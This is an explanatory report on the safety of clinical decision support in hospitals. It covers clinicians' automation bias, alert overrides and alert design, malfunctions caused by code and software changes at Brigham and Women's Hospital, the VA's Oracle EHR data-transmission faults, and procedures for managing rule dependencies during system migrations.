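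In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short fictional cases each. The researchers used a language model to draft the recommendations and deliberately made 11 of every 21 wrong. Participants rejected 16.5% of the correct recommendations and accepted 50% of the wrong ones, even though they reported trusting the wrong ones less. After each case, they learned whether the recommendation had been correct, which clinicians rarely do in practice.

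Intensive care physicians did much better in a simulation, where they said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations they were shown, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a chart and an actor playing the nurse. The physicians recommended doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw advice that the researchers had written but presented as AI.

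These errors were easier to catch because the unsafe doses were extreme, the physicians were under no time pressure, and they had examined the patient and chosen a dose before they saw the advice. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe recommendations, so part of their success came from a general readiness to reject advice.

### How often clinicians dismiss alerts, and how often they are right

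*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts, closing them without following their recommendations. In many of the studies, reviewers then judged whether the overrides were appropriate by checking them against patients' charts and medical guidelines.

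| Subject of the alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Drugs for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

The ranges are wide partly because each study used its own criteria. They may still be too narrow, since one study in the review found only 12% of overridden kidney alerts appropriate.

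A high override rate can reflect a poor alert rather than careless clinicians. When most overrides of an allergy alert are appropriate, the hospital needs to correct or remove the alert. Hospitals need to be more cautious with kidney alerts, because in some studies most overrides were mistakes, and removing the alert would also remove warnings that clinicians should have followed.

Some of the reasons clinicians gave for overriding alerts point to faulty data. They reported outdated medication lists, incorrect allergy entries, a missing body weight, and drugs that would not interact because of how the patient took them. Bad data can therefore produce both wrong advice that some clinicians follow and false alarms that lead others to stop reading alerts.

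*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined rule-based alerts in a Seoul emergency department. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 alerts and found only 28, about one in 14, relevant to the patient. Physicians overrode 92.9% of the alerts, usually with good reason, but they also wrongly ignored 15 of the 28 relevant ones. The sample came from drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts across the department was probably higher.

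Careful design can produce better results. Smith, Lanham and colleagues (2024), in *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, worked with prescribers to design rule-based alerts for two blood thinners at Michigan Medicine. They omitted liver-function warnings because experts had not agreed on clear dosing rules. Prescribers changed the order in 83 of 243 encounters (34.2%).

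Even so, 16 of the 243 alerts (6.6%) were false because the record lacked complete coded data. For example, a prescription might give the tablet strength in a coded field and the instruction to take half a tablet in free text, which the rule could not read.

### Evidence of benefit

Decision support improves care modestly on average. In a 2020 *BMJ* meta-analysis of 108 controlled studies, Kwan, Lo and colleagues found that it raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points. Gains were typically much smaller in trials that measured whether patients reached targets such as a blood pressure goal.

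Larger figures often include benefits that do not come from medical rules. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which electronic ordering was associated with about 54% fewer medication errors of the kind caused by illegible handwriting and copying. Typed orders can prevent such errors without an advice engine.

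The trial of ATHENA, the VA's hypertension system, tested an advice engine more directly. Goldstein, Martins and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of the ATHENA Decision Support System for Hypertension Management*, randomly assigned primary care clinicians at three VA medical centres to receive either ATHENA's patient-specific advice or a simple pop-up reminder about hypertension. Clinicians who shared patients went into the same group.

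Over 15 months, 9,492 patients had a blood pressure above target. At the first such visit, clinicians with the simple reminder started or strengthened drug treatment 26% of the time. The odds of doing so were 1.26 times as high with ATHENA (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.57). Applied to the 26% rate, that odds ratio corresponds to treatment changes at about 31% of visits with ATHENA.

Average systolic pressure was 138 with ATHENA and 139 with the reminder, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that patients made too few visits, about three each, for clinicians to adjust treatment repeatedly. Because the comparison group also received a pop-up, the trial measured what detailed advice adds to a simple prompt, not how ATHENA compares with no prompt.

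### Why an error rate of 1% matters

The expected number of wrong recommendations that clinicians follow is

A = N × e × a

where N is the number of advisories, e is the share that are wrong and a is the share of wrong advisories that clinicians accept. Suppose data errors make 1% of 10,000 advisories wrong. Clinicians who accept 30% of the 100 wrong advisories make 30 errors, and those who accept 70% make 70. Not every error will injure a patient, but the formula also leaves out patients for whom the engine should have given advice and did not.

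Better data make the engine wrong less often, but they may also lead clinicians to trust it more and accept more of its wrong advice. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues cite research outside medicine showing that people are more prone to automation bias when the automation is highly accurate. If a hospital halves its engine's error rate from 1% to 0.5%, but clinicians' acceptance of wrong advice rises from 30% to 60%, they will still follow 30 wrong recommendations in every 10,000 the engine gives.

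Clinicians who are told to be more suspicious will also reject some correct advice. At the rates in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, clinicians would accept 50 of the 100 wrong advisories and reject about 1,630 of the 9,900 correct ones. The rates would differ for a real engine, because more than half of the recommendations in the experiment were wrong. Still, when most advice is correct, a small increase in general distrust can cause more rejections of correct advice than of wrong advice. Hospitals should therefore try to help clinicians recognise which recommendations are likely to be wrong.

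### Whether to interrupt

An interruptive alert stops the clinician until they answer or close it. A non-interruptive one appears beside the order or in a panel, and the clinician can carry on without responding.

Patient Safety Solutions' *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing* (2021) summarises a review of interruptive alerts in outpatient care, in which most studies found improvements in prescribing, including fewer errors. Making alerts non-interruptive does not solve the problem of irrelevant alerts. The alerts in Seoul required no response, and physicians still missed more than half of the relevant ones.

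It makes sense to reserve pop-ups for advice that is urgent and usually correct. A suggestion to start a thiazide can appear in a side panel, but a pop-up is justified if a doctor is about to sign a thiazide order for a patient with a potassium of 2.9.

Some systems use a hard stop, which blocks the order until the clinician changes it or gets approval. Poly and colleagues note that hard stops may reduce inappropriate overrides but need careful use. A hard stop based on faulty data can block correct treatment, so its data should come from a live and reliable source.

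Showing the same pop-up again is unlikely to persuade a prescriber who has already rejected it. In the Michigan trial, prescribers who saw the alert more than once in an encounter overrode it 62 times and accepted its suggested order eight times.

### Timing the advice

*Right Idea, Wrong Time* (2025) describes changes to three interruptive alerts at a large US health system. The team moved one of them, a prompt to screen patients for HIV, to the moment when the clinician was already ordering laboratory tests. The alert then fired 87% less often, while monthly screening orders rose from 3,561 to 4,547. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

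For an administrative alert, the team added a four-hour lockout, during which the alert could not fire again. Firings fell by 86% and compliance stayed the same. The third alert concerned discrepancies in children's head measurements. It had been appearing during video visits, so the team restricted it to in-person visits.

A lockout is riskier for a drug alert. If a doctor closes a thiazide warning at 10:00 and the laboratory reports a lower potassium level at 11:00, a four-hour lockout would hide the new danger. The lockout should end whenever a relevant fact changes.

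Timing may also affect automation bias. In Festor and colleagues' experiment, physicians chose a dose before they saw the advice, which gave them something to compare it with. The experiment did not test the opposite order, so it can't show how much this helped. An alert that appears when a doctor signs an order has the same advantage, because the doctor has already made a choice, but accepting the advice at that point means redoing the order. An engine that suggests starting a drug could wait until the clinician has reviewed the patient's blood pressure and medicines.

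### Showing the facts and their dates

A clinician can check advice quickly if the pop-up shows the facts behind it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer to a computer more as its advice becomes harder to verify. A doctor who has to open three screens to find a patient's potassium level, medicines and blood pressure will probably check less often.

Festor and colleagues' eye-tracking data also support putting the facts in the pop-up itself. Physicians looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look back at the chart or the patient monitor more often to find out what was wrong. The eye-tracking equipment worked for only half the participants.

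The facts in a pop-up must be specific. During the ATHENA trial, a clinician commented that naming the particular contraindication was more useful than saying that one existed, and the team changed the display. If the pop-up shows "Potassium 2.9" instead of "contraindication present", the doctor knows what to correct without having to search for it.

The labels on data shown in alerts need the same care. In Michigan, a clinician reported that the kidney function value in an alert was wrong because it differed from the one elsewhere in the record. Both values were correct, but the alert used creatinine clearance, which the dosing rules for these drugs depend on, while the record displayed the glomerular filtration rate, a different estimate of kidney function. The team added an explanation to the alert. Without one, a doctor might reject correct advice because the data look faulty.

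Each result also needs its own date, alongside the "data as of" time.

A written explanation of the reasoning is less dependable than the input facts, which the clinician can compare with the patient and the chart. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations from learned models do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. For example, a well-written case for a thiazide could make the advice more convincing without revealing that the potassium result is old.

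### Stating what the engine did not check

Clinicians may assume that an engine checks more than it does. Chan and colleagues list this assumption among the ways a drug-advice system can cause errors. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues did not tell the students which kinds of error the alerts covered, which may have encouraged some students to treat getting no alert as approval. *When Silence Signals Safety*, a 2026 editorial on AI systems that screen prescriptions, warns that clinicians may take the absence of an alert as confirmation that an order is correct.

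A pop-up can list the gaps in its data that matter for its advice, such as "medicines from other prescribers not checked". Clinicians would soon stop reading a long standard list, so the engine should show only the gaps that affect the patient on the screen.

This does not help when no pop-up appears. For a rule that guards against serious harm, the order screen could show a short status line even when the rule triggers no pop-up. Clinicians could then distinguish "Potassium 4.1 checked at 14:00" from "potassium check unavailable", which would otherwise both show nothing. A green tick or the word "safe" would be a poor choice because it suggests that the engine has checked the whole prescription.

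### Asking for confirmation of a critical fact

When one uncertain fact determines whether the advice is safe, the engine can prompt the clinician to check it before making the recommendation. The thiazide rule could display the question "Does the patient take any blood pressure tablets from another clinic?" The patient is often in the room and can answer.

None of the experiments above tested such a question, so the case for it rests on reasoning. The question prompts the clinician to check one named fact, which is easier than reviewing the whole recommendation. The answer can also supply information that no database holds. However, a busy clinician can click "yes" without asking the patient, and is more likely to do so if the question appears every time or if the expected answer is already selected.

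The engine should ask a clinician for a fact only when the information in the record is missing, old or contradictory. Fetching the latest laboratory result automatically is better than asking a doctor to confirm it from memory. Where the hospital's rules allow, the engine should save the clinician's answer in the record so that the next clinician does not have to answer the same question.

### Warning about the limits of computer data

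ATHENA's screen included a statement about the limits of computer data and the importance of clinical judgement. Clinicians interacted with the advisory in some way for 63% of patients, which suggests that they did not simply ignore it. But the trial did not compare screens with and without the statement, so the statement's effect is unknown.

Other evidence suggests that a general warning does little. The students in the prescribing experiment were explicitly told to double-check, but 64.3% still left out the safe drug after a false alert. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues report that training about automation bias, prompts to verify and exposure to automation failures have had little success.

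A general warning that advice may be wrong is the same whether the data are right or wrong, so it can't help clinicians decide which advice to question. A specific message, such as a notice that the laboratory feed failed last night, can help them decide. A hospital may still want the general warning, but it should not count it as a safeguard when assessing the risk of wrong advice.

An advisory for the thiazide rule might combine these choices as follows. The wording is an illustration and not medical guidance.

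> Consider starting a thiazide diuretic
>
> Blood pressure: 152/94, today at 13:50
>
> Potassium: 4.1 on 12 May, no newer result as of today at 14:00
>
> Thiazide on this clinic's medication list: none
>
> Not checked: medicines from other prescribers
>
> Does the patient take any blood pressure tablets from another clinic? Yes / No / Not known

The button to order the drug would appear after the clinician answers "No". A short comment box, like the one in ATHENA, would let the clinician report a wrong fact.

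### Is a clinician in charge an adequate safeguard?

Developers and hospitals often argue that an advice engine is safe because a clinician makes the final decision, and some evidence supports them. In Seoul, physicians responded appropriately to 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts, and in Festor and colleagues' study, physicians stopped most of the dangerous doses. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* found that physicians changed about 30% of the computer readings in 159,630 electrocardiograms. Less experienced physicians accepted more of the readings.

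But clinicians catch some errors much more easily than others. The irrelevant alerts in Seoul were easier to notice because they were a familiar nuisance, and the unsafe doses in intensive care because they were extreme. Errors from stale or missing data are harder to catch because the resulting advice usually looks normal, as when the system suggests a thiazide based on an old potassium result.

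The Swedish electrocardiograms are probably a better guide to plausible errors, because the doctors were treating real patients and using a computer that was usually right. They left 40% of its wrong readings uncorrected. That figure comes from one type of software in one region, and a hospital can't assume its own clinicians will do better or worse with a different engine.

A hospital can therefore treat clinicians' review as a partial safeguard against wrong advice on the screen. To claim more, it would need to measure how often its own clinicians catch realistic data errors at normal working speed. Review is a weaker safeguard against missing advice. A clinician may notice the problem independently, but nothing on the screen prompts them to look, and the students in the prescribing experiment missed most of the dangerous drugs when the expected alert did not appear. To protect patients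 from these silent failures, a hospital needs checks that do not depend on clinicians noticing them.

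## Managing upgrades, recoding and migration of the record system

An advice engine that has given correct advice for years can start to fail when another system changes, such as when the pharmacy adopts a new drug code, the laboratory replaces a test, or the vendor upgrades the record software. The people who make the change may not know that a medical rule depends on the old arrangement.

The table applies some changes of this kind to the example thiazide rule, assuming that nobody updates the mapping.

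| Change | What the engine finds | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics start using a new code for hypertension | No hypertension in newly diagnosed patients | No suggestion for those patients |
| The vendor moves blood pressure readings to another field | No new readings | Suggestions stop or rely on old readings |
| The laboratory gives potassium a new code | Only results from before the change | Engine suggests a thiazide despite a new low result |
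| The pharmacy system renames the status "active" as "current" | No active thiazide for anyone | Engine suggests a second thiazide |
| An outside service that classifies drugs fails | No drug in the thiazide class | Engine suggests a second thiazide |

The same change can have opposite effects on different rules. A new potassium code makes the thiazide rule give dangerous advice, but it would stop a separate rule from warning doctors about low potassium.

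A prescription's status can also change because staff misunderstand a new screen. VA has been replacing VistA, its old record system, with a commercial one from Oracle Health. At the VA clinic in Columbus, Ohio, nurses using the new record pressed a button marked "complete" to show that they had finished reviewing a patient's medicines. The button made the medication orders inactive, and nurses unintentionally cancelled more than 1,000 orders for nearly 550 patients, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024). An engine that counts only active prescriptions would have treated those patients as no longer taking the drugs.

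### A new code for amiodarone

In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The hospital had written its own outpatient record software, so the researchers could examine the source code and interview the developers.

One rule concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms that can make the thyroid gland underactive or overactive. The rule suggested a thyroid test if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had one in the past year. It identified the drug by its internal code, 40.

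In November 2009 the code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. The fault developed slowly:

1. Patients already taking amiodarone kept code 40 in their records, so the rule continued to fire for them.
2. Patients who started the drug after the change had code 7099, which the rule did not recognise. For the first year this made no difference, because the rule would not have fired until they had taken the drug for a year.
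3. From November 2010 these newer patients began to reach the one-year mark, and their alerts failed to appear.
4. As patients with code 40 stopped taking the drug and patients with code 7099 took their place, the number of alerts gradually fell.

Running the rule on a test patient with the new code and a start date more than a year in the past would have exposed the fault on the first day, whereas alert counts in the weeks after the change would have looked normal.

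Wright found the fault by accident in February 2013, while demonstrating the software for a comparison of vendors' products. The amiodarone alert was meant to show a working rule, but it did not fire for several test patients who had taken the drug for more than a year without a thyroid test. The hospital corrected the rule the next day to accept both codes, and the number of alerts jumped.

The researchers estimated from the alert's normal pattern that it should have fired 33,293 times during the fault. It fired 23,519 times, so about 9,774 alerts, or 29%, were missing. Fewer patients were affected, because the alert can fire repeatedly for the same person. The estimate does not show how many patients missed a thyroid test, since some doctors would have ordered one without the alert.

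### An accidental edit to the lead-screening rule

After this discovery, the team plotted the daily firings of all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. One alert suggested a blood lead test for children aged 23 to 29 months who had no result from the previous six months. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children. The alert's firings dropped abruptly in 2009, then stopped, and resumed in 2011. Similar alerts for children aged one, three and four worked throughout.

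The cause was hard to establish. Staff were supposed to record every rule change by hand in a separate database, but it listed no change to this rule since 2006. Through the source code, the team found a little-known automatic log, which showed several edits around the right time. Because of a software fault in the log, they could not tell when or in what order the edits were made, so they had to restore backup tapes from a month before and a month after the malfunction.

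The tapes showed that somebody had added two conditions to the rule, one on the patient's sex and one on smoking status, without specifying which values to accept. The software treated each incomplete condition as false. Since every condition had to be true, the rule could not fire for any child. Somebody later removed both conditions, again without recording the change.

The researchers suspect that an employee meant to edit another rule and opened this one by mistake. Any testing would then have focused on the rule the employee thought they had changed. The hospital did not routinely check that its other rules still worked.

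About 176,708 alerts failed to appear over 850 days, or 208 a day. Far fewer children were affected, because the software generated the alert again whenever a new user opened a child's chart or anyone changed it.

### An upgrade that produced 859,000 extra alerts

Another fault came from an upgrade that the hospital considered low-risk. While tidying the code that handled reminders, programmers added a command to keep the variables in one part of the program separate from variables with the same names elsewhere. This should have made the software easier to maintain without changing what it did.

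During the fault, reminders of all kinds fired for the wrong patients, often several times each. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy displayed suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol screening. An alert for chlamydia screening, which normally fired a few hundred times a day, fired more than 3,000 times on a Sunday and again on the Monday. Across the system, alerts fired 1,240,017 times instead of the expected 380,835.

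Many users complained immediately, and the hospital fixed the fault within a few days. The medical rules had not changed, so reviewing them before the upgrade would not have prevented the fault.

### A drug classification service that returned nothing

The last of the four faults began when staff restarted a server. An alert suggested an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. Antiplatelet drugs make blood clots less likely. To avoid maintaining a list of these drugs, the rule's designers relied on an outside service to identify each drug's class.

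After the restart, a database problem made the service report that no drugs belonged to the antiplatelet classes. The rule therefore classed every patient with coronary artery disease as not taking an antiplatelet drug. Over 19 days the alert fired 94,343 times instead of the expected 24,751. A clinician who followed it could have prescribed a second antiplatelet drug, which raises the risk of bleeding.

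An empty list looks like a valid answer, whereas an error message would have signalled that the answer was missing. The engine could have caught the fault by checking that aspirin was still in the antiplatelet class before using the list.

Users reported the incorrect alerts almost at once, but the teams did not find and fix the cause until the end of the 19 days. The two faults that suppressed alerts lasted for years.

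### How common these faults are

Brigham had unusually many rules and its own software, so Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 said malfunctions happened at least once a year.

Eighteen respondents named upgrades of the record software as a contributing factor in malfunctions, and 18 named changes to codes or data fields. Twelve named rules switched on or off by mistake, and ten named an upgrade of another clinical system. User reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 of the 29 organisations, and ongoing testing had revealed them at nine. No respondent was totally confident that their organisation could catch every malfunction before it reached users.

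The survey can't show how common malfunctions are in hospitals generally. It went to a professional mailing list, and people who had dealt with a malfunction were probably more likely to reply. Respondents could report only the faults they knew about, so a problem like the amiodarone one would go unreported if nobody had discovered it. Two of the answer choices, "4 or more times a year" and "1–6 times a year", overlapped. Still, the survey makes it unlikely that Brigham's problems came only from its home-made software, because nearly all organisations on the mailing list seem to have used commercial record systems.

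In 2018, Wright, Ai and colleagues classified a larger set of cases, 68 malfunctions from 14 US sites, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*. They gathered the cases through interviews, an online form, and analysis of alert counts and users' comments. Mistakes in designing or building the rule caused 25 of the malfunctions. Most of the rest involved changes in software, data or connected systems.

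| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New code or term | 10 | A new brand of the epilepsy drug carbamazepine was missing from a rule that suggested blood level checks |
| Defect in the record software | 10 | A tool for importing rules scrambled some diagnosis codes |
| Move between computer environments | 7 | Staff accidentally moved an unfinished rule into the live system |
| New kind of value | 6 | The stored unit for weight changed from pounds to kilograms |
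| Outside service | 4 | Results from a service that assesses imaging orders stopped reaching the record |

The moves in the third row happen because hospitals usually develop rules in one copy of the record software, test them in a second and use them in a third. An analyst may move a rule to the live system but forget to move its value set. Some hospitals had to rebuild each rule by hand in every copy, which often introduced differences between them.

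A code can stay the same while the values recorded under it change. A rule that expects a potassium result such as 4.0 may fail when the laboratory enters "specimen hemolyzed", meaning that red blood cells in the sample broke open and made the result unreliable.

In 33 of the 68 cases, the malfunction made a rule fire when it should not have, and in 18 it stopped a rule from firing when it should have. The true share of silent failures is probably higher, because users reported 37 of the cases and mostly report what they can see. When the imaging service's results stopped arriving, its alerts fell from more than 1,000 a day to zero for four days, and no user complained. An automatic check on the number of alerts revealed the fault.

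A 2024 literature review found 28 articles that described 130 malfunctions. It added hardware errors, data sources and organisational policy to the list of causes. Only 29 of the 130 descriptions (22%) mentioned a possible effect on patients, so the literature contains much more information about how engines fail than about how much harm results. The review found no malfunctions in engines built on shared standards such as CDS Hooks, but this is weak evidence that such engines are safer, because few researchers had studied malfunctions in them.

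### Wrong drug identifiers at VA

Replacing a whole record system changes thousands of codes, fields and connections at once. A large organisation usually replaces its system one site at a time, so the old and new systems have to exchange data for years.

VA switched its first medical centre, in Spokane, Washington, to the new record in October 2020, and four more sites followed in 2022. Patients can use any VA site, so the prescribing checks at the older sites also need to cover drugs prescribed at the new ones. The VA Office of Inspector General describes the intended process:

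1. A doctor at a site with the new record prescribes a drug.
2. The new record sends the prescription to the Health Data Repository, a database shared by all VA sites. The message includes VA's unique number for that drug.
3. The patient later visits a site that still uses VistA, where a doctor orders another drug.
4. The older software fetches the drug number from the repository. It uses the number to check the new order for interactions, duplicates and allergies.

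An error in Oracle Health's software corrupted some of the numbers in the second step. The error affected prescriptions that went through VA's mail-order pharmacies, which fill about 80% of outpatient prescriptions. When a pharmacy processed two or more prescriptions together, the software could give different drugs the same number.

A doctor at an older site could get a warning about a drug the patient did not take, or no warning about one the patient did take, even though the patients received the right medicines and the information in the new record was correct. The older site's checking rules could be sound and still produce these errors.

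The fault was discovered on 31 March 2023, nearly two and a half years after the first site switched. A clinician at an older site got an interaction warning, and staff noticed that the two drugs did not interact. Specialists found the same day that the wrong identifiers had caused the warning.

Before the launch, Oracle Health tested the connection under a plan from VA's modernisation office. The plan concentrated on whether data travelled from the new record to the repository, but did not cover whether the data were still accurate when a doctor at an older site used them. Tracing a test prescription through to a warning on a VistA screen could have exposed the error, provided the test included two drugs in the same mail order.

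The investigation also found that some prescriptions and allergies were missing from the repository, some appeared twice, and some drugs that doctors had stopped still looked active. Part of the problem was that the written specification for the connection did not cover events such as a doctor discontinuing a prescription, so even software that followed it perfectly would have left the older sites with outdated medication lists.

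### 120,000 patients or 250,000?

Accounts of the VA case give two different patient counts. The mail-order fault put wrong identifiers in the prescription data of about 120,000 patients. About 67,000 of them had also received care and prescriptions at an older site, where the wrong data could affect a safety check.

The figure of 250,000 covers all the transmission faults. VA could not determine which patients those faults had affected, so it counted everyone with a prescription or a recorded drug allergy at a site using the new record. In September 2023 there were about 190,000 patients with a prescription and 126,000 with an allergy. About 68,000 patients were in both groups, so the total was

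190,000 + 126,000 − 68,000 = 248,000

Neither figure is a count of patients harmed. At a congressional hearing in February 2024, the subcommittee's chairman, Matthew Rosendale, spoke as if all 250,000 had already had problems. David Case, the deputy inspector general, explained that they were at risk if they went to an older site. The House Committee on Veterans' Affairs published the hearing record as *Electronic Health Record Modernization Deep Dive* (2025).

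### A software patch that left the old data wrong

Oracle Health corrected the software on 7 April 2023, a week after the discovery. New prescriptions then carried the right identifiers, but the patch did not correct the wrong ones already in the repository. In December 2023, a doctor at an older site could still get a misleading check because of a prescription written before the patch.

VA had asked Oracle Health to resend the affected data, but VA's Pharmacy Council withdrew the request in November 2023. VA prescriptions are valid for up to a year, so the council expected the last affected ones to expire by 7 April 2024. Robert Silverman, who chaired the council, told the hearing that no process existed for resending the data or correcting them in the repository. Building one would have taken about six months and diverted money and attention from other pharmacy improvements.

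By November that was a reasonable argument, because the repair would have been ready only after the prescriptions had expired. It would have been much weaker in April 2023. A six-month project that started then could have finished in October and spared patients about half a year of unreliable checks.

VA also ran a program that marked old records as inactive so that the safety checks would ignore them. The program marked a record only once it was 485 days old, so the last affected records would stay in use until August 2024.

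In the meantime, VA told prescribers at older sites to check these patients' medicines by hand. This took several steps, and some VA patients take 10 to 20 drugs or more. The instructions applied to 166 medical centres, but the VA Office of Inspector General found that VA had no process for confirming that frontline staff had received them or were doing the checks. VA also offered an optional reminder in the older software that identified patients who had used a site with the new record. This was probably more reliable than an email, because it appeared while the doctor was treating the patient.

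### VA's statement on harm

Neil Evans, the acting head of VA's record programme, told the hearing, "We have not found an instance of harm", referring to drug interactions that the repository faults might have hidden. The statement is weak evidence that nobody came to harm, because VA had not systematically reviewed the patients' care. In December 2023 a VA leader told the inspectors that they knew of no comprehensive plan for such a review.

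The inspectors described one patient whose care had suffered. The patient took prednisone every day because their adrenal glands did not make enough cortisol, a hormone essential for life. In spring 2023 the patient entered a residential treatment programme at an older site. The medication data from the new record did not include the latest prednisone prescription, so the patient appeared to have finished the drug at least three months earlier, and staff did not prescribe it. They also overrode a false interaction warning about another medicine.

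On the fifth day the patient felt faint, behaved unusually and told a nurse that the prednisone was a lifelong treatment. The patient found the prescription on a mobile phone. Staff called an ambulance. The patient got prednisone at a local emergency room and returned that evening.

This case involved a missing prescription, not a missed interaction, so it does not contradict Evans's statement. It does show that the statement was too narrow to settle whether the faulty data had harmed patients. Staff could have found the prescription in a separate viewer that displayed both records, but nothing in the older record showed that anything was missing.

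The VA Office of Inspector General has since closed all nine of its recommendations from the inspection as implemented. It closed the recommendation on notifying patients in November 2024, the one on correcting the data in February 2025 and the one on reviewing patients for harm in May 2025. The closure list does not include a count of patients harmed.

### The rollout in late 2026

VA stopped most further installations in April 2023 to fix problems at the first five sites. According to GAO, the US government's audit office, the exception was a hospital in North Chicago, which VA runs jointly with the Department of Defense and which switched in March 2024.

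The rollout resumed in April 2026. A VA spokesperson told MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that the number of medical centres on the new record had risen from six to 14 by early June. Three more followed in August (Hughes, 2026, *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 3 medical centers in Indiana*). VA scheduled Anchorage and Cleveland for October and plans 26 further sites in 2027. It also wants to extend Oracle's contract through 2031 so that every medical centre can switch (Graham, 2026, *VA seeks to extend its Oracle health record contract through 2031*).

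The old and new records will therefore have to exchange data for several more years, and the amount of exchange may grow before it shrinks. If a share p of sites uses the new record and a patient visits two sites at random, the chance that the two sites use different records is 2p(1 − p). That is 18% when a tenth of sites have switched, roughly VA's position in August 2026, and 50% when half have. Real patients mostly use nearby sites, which VA often switches together, so the true percentages are probably lower. But the connection between an organisation's records is still likely to matter most around the middle of a migration, when staff may no longer think of it as new.

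Safety concerns continue. In September 2025, VA told doctors and pharmacists not to use a dose-checking tool in the new record because users could not verify which of its content was correct, according to The Spokesman-Review. A letter from Congressman Baumgartner (2026) acknowledged progress but listed Inspector General recommendations that were still open in August 2026, including two on major performance incidents. *VA physicians' and dentists' association urges pause* (Graham, 2026) reports that the association wants independent patient safety reviews and repairs at existing sites before VA switches more sites to the new record. *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that a former Oracle employee alleges the company laid her off for warning about poor training and unresolved clinical problems.

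### A change procedure

Although a hospital cannot stop its pharmacy, laboratory and software vendor from changing their systems, it can arrange to learn of changes in advance and to keep the rules working while those changes take effect.

Managing these changes starts with a dependency list, which records every code, field, status, unit, value set and outside service that each rule uses, and who controls it. Staff must also be able to search the list in reverse, so that when the pharmacy proposes to retire code 40, they can find every rule that uses it within minutes. The list has to include shared components. In one of the 2018 cases, an employee corrected a value set for coronary artery disease to fix one rule and broke another that used the same set. Software can build much of the list by searching the rules, but someone has to add dependencies that don't appear in them, such as the server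 behind a classification service.

The owners of the source systems then need to agree to give notice before a change. A useful notice gives the old and new codes, the date, and whether existing records will keep the old code. That last detail would have revealed the amiodarone problem. The agreement should cover upgrades, server restarts and new codes, even when the owner considers them low-risk. It should also name a person on the advice engine's team who must reply before the change goes ahead, because an emailed notice may go unread.

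Before a code changes, the team adds the new code to the value set and keeps the old one. Replacing code 40 with 7099 in the amiodarone rule would have restored alerts for newer patients but stopped them for everyone who still had the old code. How long the value set needs both codes depends on how far back the rule searches the record.

| Fact in the rule | How far back the rule looks | When the team can remove the old code |
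|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test | One year | One year after the last result with the old code |
| Current amiodarone | As long as the patient takes it | When no current prescription has the old code |
| Hypertension diagnosis | The whole record | Only after someone has recoded the stored diagnoses |

The pharmacy must not reuse the old code for a different drug during this period. If it does, the rule will match both drugs, and the team will have to limit each code by date.

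When a hospital replaces its record system, it can run the rules on data from both the old and new systems and compare the results for each patient. Comparing total numbers of alerts is not enough, as the Indianapolis comparison showed. Someone should trace each difference to its cause while the old system is still accessible. The comparison also has to include patients who receive care at both sites using the old system and sites using the new one, because VA's faults affected only the data that passed between them.

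On the day of the change, the team needs a way to undo it and criteria for when to do so. At the 2024 hearing, Rosendale said VA had immediately withdrawn a pharmacy update in April 2023 because dosage instructions were getting lost. An automatic log should record every edit to a rule, including who made it and what the rule contained before. Staff should test that log, because Brigham's log failed when investigators needed it.

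If a fault gets through, the team has to correct the program and find every place that stored the wrong data, including the engine's own database, any shared repository and any saved scores or advice. After the QRISK2 error, for instance, TPP had to correct the mapping and identify patients with wrong stored scores. The best repair is to resend the correct data from the original source, and the team should build a way to do that before the migration starts.

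If correct data are not yet available, the engine should treat the affected facts as unknown and prompt the clinician to check them. Deleting or deactivating a wrong entry can be dangerous. If a patient's blood thinner has the wrong identifier and the entry is removed or deactivated, an interaction check would treat the patient as not taking the drug. VA avoided most of this risk by deactivating only prescriptions that should already have expired. The repair is complete when someone has looked up a sample of affected patients on the screens clinicians use and found the right drugs, results and warnings.

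## Keeping the medical rules up to date

An advice engine can read a patient's record correctly and still give wrong advice, or none, because its medical rules are out of date. Suppose a hospital has adopted a blood pressure target of 130/80, but its thiazide rule still uses 140/90. If a nurse records a reading of 134/84, the rule does not fire, and checks on the data would not detect the problem because the correct reading reached the engine within seconds.

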